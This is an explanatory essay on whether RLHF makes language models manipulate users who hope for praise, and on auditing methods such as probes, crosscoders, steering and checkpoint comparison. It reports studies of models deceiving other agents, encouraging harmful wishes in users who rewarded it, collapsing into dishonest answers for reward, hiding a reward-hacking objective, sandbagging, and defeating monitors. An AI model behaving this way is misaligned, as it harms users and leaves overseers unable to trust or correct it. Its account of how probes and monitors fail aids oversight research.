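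### A game that requires knowing the other player

*Theory of mind* is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a persuasion game in which general habits of persuasion don't help. A persuader must get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of these.

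There are nine facts in total, and the target lacks four of them. It initially favours proposal C, and the persuader's goal is to get it to choose A. The target switches to A if it learns two particular facts, but chooses B if it learns all four. The persuader can't lie, so it has to work out which facts to reveal. The target is a scripted bot that believes what it is told and truthfully answers questions about its knowledge and preferences. In *revealed* games the persuader sees the target's knowledge and preferences from the start, and in *hidden* games it has to ask about them.

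A persuader who discloses n facts at random wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ · [ 1 − 2·(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ ].

The first factor is the chance that the disclosures leave out the two facts that would spoil the plan, and the bracketed term is the chance that they then include both useful facts. The product peaks at 7.5%, when n is 6.

The 124 human participants won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it replies, won 78% of the revealed games. In the hidden games, it did 11 points worse than people and not reliably better than chance. It seldom asked for the information it needed, and it gave away an average of 2.3 facts in its opening message, compared with 0.5 for people.

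Hinting to o1-preview that it could ask about preferences didn't help. But when Moore and colleagues replaced free conversation with an explicit choice between asking and disclosing on every turn, it won 80% of the hidden games, though they ran only 20. This suggests that the model could use information about another player's mind but mostly failed to seek it.

### Winning people over without asking

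In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, o3, against three kinds of target: the same bot, a person playing a role who was assigned preferences and paid a bonus for choosing well according to them, and a person with their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

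| Target | Game | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Scripted bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own preferences | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

o3 failed almost completely to persuade the bot when it had to find out what the bot knew and wanted. It persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, although its lead in the games where this information was hidden could be due to chance.

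Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. In the hidden role-playing games, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time, but o3 persuaded 51% of the people. So o3 didn't succeed by choosing the right facts for each person. It disclosed an average of 4.4 facts per game and asked about the other person's knowledge or preferences only 0.4 times. The researchers say that o3 flooded the conversation with information when people had their own preferences. In some conversations it also seems to have tried to change what people valued, for example by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

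Some of the difference comes from the targets. People volunteered information that the bot would not have revealed. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first choice, while a person could go along with the persuader without being worse off. In about a fifth of the role-playing games, the person's choice was better for them than the bot's would have been. Much of this persuasion was therefore probably harmless.

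The follow-up therefore shows that persuasive success is poor evidence of reasoning about minds, but o3 may still have a user model. The researchers acknowledge that o3 could have failed against the bot because it plans badly over several turns or expects a more cooperative partner.

Maya's situation is also closer to a revealed game. She says in her first message that she is proud of the plan, so a model doesn't need to ask what she hopes for. With people who had their own preferences, o3 won 94% of the revealed games and 43% of the hidden ones, as we would expect if it used what it was told about them. But the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

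### Have stronger models closed the gap?

There seem to be no published MindGames results for models newer than o3. The nearest substitute is a task in which the model changes beliefs by arranging events instead of talking. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models goals such as making one character wrongly believe that an object is in a certain room. A model could let the character see the object there, send them out, and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. In a different setting, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents formed accurate beliefs about opponents at every level of "she thinks that I think" reasoning tested.

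The weakness that MindGames exposed in o1-preview and o3 may therefore not last. But the characters in the task by Slater and colleagues go wherever the model sends them, so the model never has to discover what anyone wants. The researchers also can't rule out that models used shortcuts. GPT-5's success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital, than people's did.

### When information about the person matters

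Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot that encouraged harmful wishes only in the few users who rewarded it for doing so. The chatbot therefore had not learned to do this with every user, but it may have been reacting to telltale phrases rather than forming a picture of the person.

An experiment on debating comes closer to showing dependence, because the researchers could remove the information about the target. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to change another language model's opinion. Before each turn, the persuader's prompt listed three likely objections and a separate classifier's estimate of how far the target agreed with each. They scored the persuader by the average shift in the target's agreement, on a 100-point scale.

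| Persuader | Without the predictions | With the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| After training with the predictions | 14.5 | 19.2 |

Before training, the persuader did no better with predictions of its opponent's views than without them. After training, its score fell by 4.7 points when the predictions were removed. A little over half of the total improvement remained without them, so training seems to have taught the model both general habits of persuasion and a way to use information about its target. Removing the predictions might have lowered the score just by making the input unfamiliar, but this effect is probably small, since a persuader trained without any predictions scored about the same (14.7) as this one did with them removed.

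Reward taught the model to use information it had previously ignored, which is the kind of change we would expect if the concern is right. However, the prompt supplied that information, so the experiment did not test what the model had inferred for itself. The model was also rewarded for changing a mind rather than for pleasing anyone, and its targets were language models. Against a Llama target not used in training, the persuader with predictions did slightly worse than the one without them.

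### Changing what the model believes about people

Researchers can also change a model's beliefs about its users and test whether its behaviour changes too. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. One set described users as mostly helping others, and another described them as mostly exploiting others. The copy trained on exploitative users inferred bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies.

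The researchers placed this suspicious model in a simulation with four other agents who shared a limited resource. In the first month of every run, the model privately planned to mislead them, and all 15 groups used up the resource. A changed view of people may therefore lead to deception, but the same training also raised the model's scores for manipulative personality traits, so the deception may come from a changed character and not from the new beliefs.

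More surprisingly, the suspicious model was more likely to judge that users wanted validation, yet its replies were the least sycophantic. A model can apparently represent a wish for praise more strongly and still flatter people less, so flattery depends on how the model uses that representation.

Fine-tuning alters the whole network, which makes such results hard to interpret. A more precise approach is to change the model's inference about the user as it answers, without changing the weights. The refusal experiment by Holmov and colleagues did this for a user's apparent hostility. The closest study for flattery is *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026). Its prompts included thousands of requests for personal advice and posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, as well as trivia questions and ordinary chatbot conversations.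 Language models scored how strongly each person seemed to want validation, emotional support, practical information and so on. The researchers then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, and steered the models along the probes' directions.

When researchers strengthened the models' inference that a person wanted emotional support or validation, replies became more validating. Strengthening the inference that the person wanted information made replies less validating and made the models slightly better at challenging the person's flawed assumptions. Effects on factual questions were weak and inconsistent.

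Steering can spoil a model's answers, so Cheng and colleagues also scored the replies with a reward model. Scores fell by about 10% at most when they steered the model's assumptions about the user, but sometimes by more than half when they steered along directions for sycophancy. Steering the behaviour directly is the more common method. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used it to move a Gemma model's rate of sycophancy between 63% and 82%. Cheng and colleagues take their comparison as a sign that assumptions about the user help produce flattery. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the directions may capture the wording of a message instead. Reward models also predict what people prefer, so a steady score doesn't show that the advice stayed good.

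The study measured flattery, not manipulation. Its models had already been through post-training, so it can't show whether RLHF created the link between what a model infers the user wants and its flattery, or whether the link came from human conversation, where people often want reassurance.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a model on exploitable feedback and then removed its inferences about the person. Methods for both steps exist, and an experiment could combine them as follows.

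Researchers would train three copies of one model on conversations with simulated users. Only susceptible users would reward exploitation in the first copy's training, while all users would reward it in the second's, which should produce a general habit. The third copy's feedback would depend on how things turn out for the user. Before training, the researchers would fit a probe to detect a user's susceptibility, or hope of praise, and test it on wording that wasn't used to fit it. They would fit it again after training, in case training had changed how the model encodes this information.

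They would then leave each message unchanged and edit the activations while the model answers:

h′ = h − (v·h − m)·v.

Here v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the average of v·h over all users. After the edit, every user has the same value, m, along that direction. A second test would be to patch in activations from a conversation with a less susceptible user.

If the first copy relies on its user model to manipulate, the edit should sharply reduce manipulation of susceptible users. It should have little effect on the second copy, whose habit doesn't depend on the person. Editing along random directions, or directions for unrelated attributes such as age, should have much less effect. Making the same edits to the model from before training would show whether training created the dependence or it was already there.

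The edited model also has to remain helpful on ordinary tasks. Otherwise, the edit might have reduced manipulation just by damaging the model. Tasks with checkable answers, such as writing spreadsheet formulas, would measure helpfulness better than a reward model's score. Some loss of tact would be natural, since the useful answer to Maya also uses the model's picture of her hope for praise when it acknowledges her months of work.

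Either outcome could mislead. If manipulation continued, the model might be storing the same information in another direction that the edit missed. If manipulation fell, the direction might represent the phrase "really proud" rather than the user's hope. To check for the second problem, the researchers could include users who never mention pride and whose hopes are clear only from context, such as someone who writes that she has already shown the plan to her whole family.

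## How could rewiring be detected?

A developer who saves copies of a model before, during and after RLHF can look for rewiring by comparing them. Someone who has only the finished model can find out how it treats people like Maya, but not what training did to it. Each kind of rewiring should leave a different trace:

| Kind of change | Expected trace | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Retuning | A connection that already existed has a larger effect, or acts in new contexts | Patch the same components in both checkpoints and compare the effects |
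| Rerouting | An old probe still works, but the representation now affects different parts of the answer | Apply the old probe, then edit the representation and watch the answers |
| Re-encoding | An old probe fails and a new one works | Compare a fixed probe with a refitted one |
| New construction | A feature or circuit has no counterpart in the earlier checkpoint | Compare the checkpoints with a shared feature dictionary, then patch |

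Exchanging attention patterns between checkpoints, as Gupta and colleagues did, can then help locate the change. Nobody seems to have used these methods to track a model's representation of human intent through RLHF, so the results below mostly concern other representations.

### Fixed and refitted probes

Suppose an auditor trains a probe on the model from before RLHF to separate users who hope for praise from users who want bluntness. The probe computes a score

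s = w·h − c,

where h stands for the activations, w is the probe's direction and c is its cutoff. A positive score means "hopes for praise". A *fixed probe* keeps the same w and c for every later checkpoint. For a *refitted probe*, the auditor trains a new w and c on each checkpoint's own activations.

If the original probe and the refitted probe both work after RLHF, the representation is still roughly where it was, and any change in behaviour points to rerouting or retuning. If only the refitted probe works, training has re-encoded the information. If neither works, the model may have lost the information or may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

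But a fixed probe can also fail because its cutoff is out of date. Suppose blunt users scored about −10 before training and praise-seekers about +10, and afterwards they score +5 and +25. The old probe now classifies everyone as hoping for praise, so its accuracy drops to 50%, although it still ranks the two groups perfectly. An auditor should also report a *ranking score*, the chance that a random praise-seeker scores higher than a random blunt user. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

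In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. The answer "derivable" received a reward of b even without a valid proof. On puzzles where the statement didn't follow, the honest answer "underivable" received r, but only if the model also listed everything that did follow. If the model gets this list right with probability p, the honest answer has a higher average reward when p·r is greater than b. With p measured before training, honesty didn't collapse in any run where p·r was greater than b. When p·r was well below b, the models learned to call almost everything derivable.

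In ten runs that collapsed in this way, the models gave the honest answer on at most 1% of the underivable puzzles, but refitted probes identified the right answer with 97.5% to 98.8% accuracy. The probe from before training was only 51% to 73% accurate at its old cutoff, but its ranking score was 0.92 to 0.99. The scores of underivable puzzles had moved above the cutoff, averaging +2 to +13, while those of derivable puzzles averaged +22 to +27. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that training had re-encoded the truth, even though the old direction still worked well.

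This looks a lot like rerouting, since the model still carried the information but gave an answer that contradicted it. However, the probe read the activations just before the reply, which may also carry the model's upcoming answer. Before training, the true answer and the model's answer nearly always agreed, so the probe could have picked up both. That would explain why the scores moved towards the false answer. Bottman and Oblomkov also didn't intervene on the direction, and they used RLVR, so the reward didn't depend on a person's approval.

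*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a public version trained on maths using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Probes refitted for each version scored all 200 maths problems above all 200 factual questions, but the probes' directions in the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.44, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

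Nabi interprets this as the same information in a different geometry. The evidence for re-encoding is weaker than it looks. Even within the untrained model, the directions found by two standard methods had an average similarity of only 0.85, and about 0.73 in some layers. Wording alone also separated the two kinds of question with 96% accuracy. More importantly, Nabi compared directions but didn't report how well the untrained model's direction worked on the trained model.

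An old probe can remain useful after the direction has turned a long way, provided the two groups are far apart. Suppose they are d standard deviations apart along the new direction, with equal spread in every direction. Along an old direction with similarity 0.45 to the new one, they are 0.45·d standard deviations apart, so the old probe's ranking score is Φ(0.45·d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 6, the score is still 0.97. For d = 2, it is 0.74, compared with 0.92 for the refitted probe.

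Refitting also requires suitable examples. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study of RLVR by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which probes refitted for the task itself still separated code that cheated from honest code. Refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. So an auditor worried about Maya should probably refit on conversations in which people share their plans, rather than rely on a general deception probe.

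### Comparing checkpoints feature by feature

A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. A *crosscoder* searches more widely, by learning one dictionary of features for two checkpoints at once. Each feature j has a single activity level f on a given text, but a separate direction d in each model:

h(before) ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(before), h(after) ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(after).

The lengths of the two directions and the angle between them indicate what happened to a feature. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, use the ratio

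ρ = |d(after)| / ( |d(before)| + |d(after)| ).

If ρ is near 0.5 and the angle is small, training preserved the feature. A higher or lower ρ means that training amplified or attenuated the feature, which suggests retuning. A large angle suggests re-encoding. If ρ is close to 1, the feature seems to exist only after training, which makes it a candidate for new construction.

A crosscoder trained on the layer that holds the representation may miss rerouting. If the model represents Maya's hope exactly as before but later layers use it differently, the crosscoder will classify the feature as preserved.

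Sinha and colleagues gave three small assistants further training with six preference methods. They found that PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, largely preserved the existing geometry. In two of the three models, DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder for a probe to separate, which they attributed to rotated features using a crosscoder. ORPO, a method related to DPO, weakened the features, but it also cut one model's score on a general conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12, so the features may have weakened only because the model was badly damaged. The study concerns the difference between good and bad answers, not what the user wants, and its models were already finished assistants.

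#### Features that only look new

Crosscoders can also make existing features look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues traced this error to the penalty that keeps most features inactive (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). In the original design, the penalty grows with the length of each direction, so shrinking a weak direction to zero can give a lower total loss than representing it.

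Take a feature with activity 1, strength 1 in the assistant and strength 0.3 in the base model. For a true strength a, the crosscoder picks the length d that minimises

(a − d)² + λ·d, which gives d = max( 0, a − λ/2 ).

With λ = 0.8, the assistant's direction has length 0.6 and the base model's has length 0. The feature looks exclusive to the assistant, although the base model has it at 30% of the assistant's strength. An auditor might conclude that training created a detector for people who hope for praise, when it only strengthened an existing one.

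Minder and colleagues check for this by finding the multiple of the assistant's direction that best explains each model's activations. In the example, the best multiples are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the base model and 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 for the assistant. The base-to-assistant ratio is 0.3, which matches the true relative strength. A ratio near zero would support the claim that the feature is new. A similar check can reveal a second error, which occurs when the base model represents the same concept with a different combination of features.

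In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original design found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but many failed these checks. A different design, which keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalise length, largely avoided the problem. It found features specific to the chat model for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. None was for winning approval, but the comparison covered all of the chat model's post-training and only one middle layer, so it could easily have missed one.

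*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders don't force features to belong to one model, so researchers have to judge after training whether a feature is exclusive. Even finding a new feature wouldn't establish that there is a new circuit. The auditor would still have to show by patching that the feature changes the model's answers.

#### Could the earlier model already do it?

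Sampling many answers from the earlier checkpoint can also test whether training built something new. Du and colleagues took 29 maths problems that a base model got wrong when giving its most likely answer, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. A single sample was right 23.5% of the time, too often for lucky guesses, so training had mostly made existing solutions more likely.

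An auditor could sample the earlier model's answers to Maya in the same way and look for the exploitative one. Finding it would suggest that training had amplified something the model could already do. A failed search would be only weak evidence that the earlier model couldn't do it, because the answer might be rare. If the model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who draws 10,000 samples still has a 37% chance of seeing none.

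### Following a trait through training

*Persona vectors*, which researchers proposed in 2025, are directions for traits of the model's own character, such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers average the activations over replies that show the trait and subtract the average over replies that don't. They can then track how far a checkpoint has moved along this direction v:

movement = v·( average h now − average h at the start ) / |v|.

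If sycophancy starts rising halfway through RLHF, the developer can stop and inspect the recent feedback before the model reaches any users.

This only works if the direction keeps its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested that by extracting vectors from base-model checkpoints of Olmo 3 and adding them to a later version that had been through DPO. For the trait "evil", the vector from the checkpoint at 210 billion tokens raised the judge's score for the trait by 2.8 points, which could be chance. Vectors from 2.9 trillion tokens onwards all had a significant effect, which peaked at 19.9 points for the checkpoint at 6 trillion. The direction could therefore still steer the model after post-training, which is some evidence against thorough re-encoding. A more recent vector isn't necessarily better, since the one from the last checkpoint tested,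 at 13 trillion tokens, added only 7 points.

Directions can transfer between different models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) translated persona vectors from Llama into Qwen with a shared dictionary, to check that the dictionary aligned the two models. An auditor could run the same check on two checkpoints, using a direction that represents Maya's hope.

A sycophancy detector must also distinguish sycophancy from honest agreement. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on replies to a professor who states a belief, for instance that Bishkek is in Germany. In 29% of the replies they labelled candid, the assistant agreed because the professor was right. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify those replies as sycophantic.

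They also found that the direction that best detects a behaviour isn't always the best one for steering it. Logistic regression was better for detecting deception and a simple difference of averages was better for steering it, while the reverse was true for sycophancy. So if an auditor steers with a good probe and sees little effect, the model may still be using the information.

Persona vectors describe the model's own traits, but the concern about RLHF also involves how the model represents Maya. A model that learned to flatter everyone might move as far along the sycophancy direction as one that learned to flatter only hopeful people.

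### Changing the person and keeping the request

Behavioural tests can separate those two models without any access to their activations. The auditor keeps the request the same, varies what the message reveals about the person, and checks whether the answers still serve that person's interests. For Maya's plan, this takes four versions of the message:

| | Advertising budget missing | Advertising budget included |
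|---|---|---|
| Hopes for praise | Should mention the gap, perhaps gently | Can praise the budget |
| Wants bluntness | Should mention the gap | Can praise the budget |

The missing budget matters equally to both people, because either could lose their savings. It's harmless to use a warmer tone with the person who hopes for praise, but harmful to leave out the problem only for that person. The right-hand column helps prevent false alarms, because a sound budget deserves praise. The auditor should describe each kind of person in many ways, so that the result doesn't depend on a phrase such as "really proud".

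The auditor can also use Ward and colleagues' test of intent by telling the model that the rating is already final and checking whether it then mentions the missing budget more often.

Existing tests mostly vary social pressure instead of the person's interests. In *RAudit* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B solved 96.2% of 500 maths problems, but only 90.2% when the prompt included pressure from a user, a net loss of about 30 problems. *RAudit* also divides the number of answers that change from right to wrong by the number that change from wrong to right. A ratio above 1 means the changes do more harm than good, which separates sycophancy from a healthy willingness to reconsider.

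Auditors rarely have time to test everything, but earlier checkpoints can help them choose what to test. Huang and Cai tried to predict which fifth of their moral questions would make the finished Tülu 3 70B yield most under pressure. When they used the model's own DPO checkpoint, 90% of their picks were right, compared with 46% to 50% when they used another assistant built on the same base model and 20% expected by chance. A developer who deletes the intermediate checkpoints therefore loses a useful way to predict where the finished model will yield.

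Developers increasingly use one model to audit another by inventing test scenarios. The scenarios need to be realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), giving the auditing model a real codebase raised the average realism score of scenarios about reward hacking (earning reward by improper means) from 6.8 to 8.3 for one pair of models. Scenarios about sycophancy already scored above 8 without the codebase, and adding it changed their scores by at most 0.6 points.

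### Reading the model's reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can search it for plans. If a model writes that leaving out advertising will get a higher rating from Maya, that is better evidence of intent than many flattering answers. The auditor can also use it to decide which representation to edit next.

Reasoning that shows no sign of manipulation is much weaker evidence that a model isn't manipulative, because written reasoning doesn't always match the computation behind the answer, as research cited by Bajwa and Poesio shows. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained seldom mentioned ratings in its reasoning, so searching that reasoning for plans to win a thumbs-up would have found little. A model that flatters users out of habit has no such plan to write down.

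A model's reasoning may also be becoming less useful as evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability, roughly how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing, had declined in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A decline makes an absence of suspicious reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

The auditor can test how much the written reasoning affects the answer by editing it. If the auditor inserts "she needs to know about the missing advertising budget" and the model still leaves out the budget, the written reasoning has little effect on the answer.

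### A hidden wish to please reward models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective close to the one RLHF might produce. They trained a model to exploit invented biases in reward models, such as a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they include chocolate, and not to admit doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

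*AuditBench* (2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it. Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, but the exercise does show that people with good access can uncover a concealed objective of this kind.

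Asking the model directly would not have been enough. *Split Personality Training* (2026) used an open copy of the experiment, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and found that the model admitted to exploiting the biases 0% of the time under ordinary questioning. The biases were invented, so someone reading only the model's answers would also have had no reason to be suspicious.

The exercise was easier than a real audit in one respect, because its model had learned a specific set of facts about reward models, which left traces in both the training data and the activations. RLHF might produce something less explicit, such as a single stronger connection from the model's representation of Maya's hope to leaving something out. That connection would involve no concept of a reward model, so a search for one would miss it.

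A second exercise had less encouraging results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models deliberately performed below their ability. The auditors didn't use sparse autoencoders during the game, because training them for every model would have taken too long. Later, when they knew the answers, the researchers examined two of these models with existing autoencoders. They found features they call weak evidence at best, and couldn't agree on whether autoencoders would have helped.

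### A worked audit

Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints and tests each with 400 invented conversations in which the user hopes for praise and 400 in which the user wants bluntness. In every conversation, the user's plan lacks an advertising budget. An auditor trains a probe after SFT to detect the hope of praise and keeps it fixed, then trains a second probe anew at each checkpoint. The auditor confirms that both probes clearly outperform a classifier that sees only the wording. In the *edited* condition, the auditor changes the model's activations for users who hope for praise so that their value along the refitted probe's direction matches the average for users who want bluntness.

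| | After SFT | Halfway through RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget not mentioned, user hopes for praise | 15% | 30% | 52% |
| Budget not mentioned, user wants bluntness | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| Budget not mentioned, hopes for praise, edited | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Fixed probe, ranking score | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Refitted probe, ranking score | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The gap between the two kinds of user grows from 1 point to 36. With 400 conversations behind each figure, the 35-point increase has a standard error of about 4, so chance can't explain it. The fixed probe still works, which is evidence against re-encoding. After RLHF, the edit removes 32 of the 36 points, so the answers now depend on that direction. After SFT, the same edit made no difference to the omission, so RLHF has connected an existing representation to a new output, which is rerouting, the result that should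 worry Maya.

Other results after RLHF would have led to different conclusions:

| Hopes for praise | Wants bluntness | Edited | Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 51% | 0.95 | 0.98 | A general habit of leaving out flaws |
| 52% | 16% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.98 | A telltale phrase, or a copy of the information that the edit missed |
| 52% | 16% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.98 | Re-encoding, and the new representation drives the omission |
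| 15% | 14% | 15% | 0.58 | 0.98 | Re-encoding that did Maya no harm but broke the old monitor |
| 52% | 16% | Not possible | 0.58 | 0.60 | The answers depend on the person in some way that the probes can't read |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 0.95 | 0.98 | RLHF made the advice better for everyone |

If RLHF had only retuned the model, strengthening an existing connection, the effect would already have been present in the SFT model. That model would have left out the budget more often for the hopeful users than for the others (for example, 25% against 14%), and the edit would have closed that gap.

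Training that builds a new circuit could produce the same figures as rerouting, because the new circuit might use the old representation of Maya's hope. To tell the two apart, the auditor would look for features that exist only in the final checkpoint. Suppose one such feature tracks the rating each possible answer would receive, the check by Minder and colleagues gives a ratio near zero, and removing the feature brings omissions back down to 20%. The auditor would then have a good case that training had built something new, especially if they used patching on the SFT checkpoint and found no components that did the same job.

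Even a clear result doesn't prove that rewarding approval caused the change, because the same stage of training may have included other data. Ruling out the other data as the cause would require the comparison runs in the causal experiment, and nobody seems to have published that experiment.

### False alarms and misses

Testing many features for changes produces false alarms by chance. The crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* had 131,072 features. If an auditor tested each one for a change at the 1% level, about 1,300 would look changed even if training had done nothing. The auditor therefore has to confirm any interesting feature on new conversations and then intervene on it.

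Rare behaviour causes a similar problem for a monitor that checks individual conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains an exploiting answer, and the monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 that contain an exploiting answer and 999 that don't, so about 92% of its alarms are false. The total number of flags is also hard to interpret, because the monitor would raise about 1,000 for a model that never exploited anyone, compared with 1,089 for this model.

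A detector's misses are harder to count, because nobody knows how many cases of rewiring exist. The probe that had detected sleeper agents did little better than guessing on the RLHF model that Wen and colleagues trained, which suggests that detectors that work on planted flaws may not work on flaws that feedback produces. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found for a fixed probe.

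The choice of conversations also limits what an audit can find. The audit in the worked example would catch a model that hides problems from proud shop owners but miss one that had learned to keep lonely people talking.
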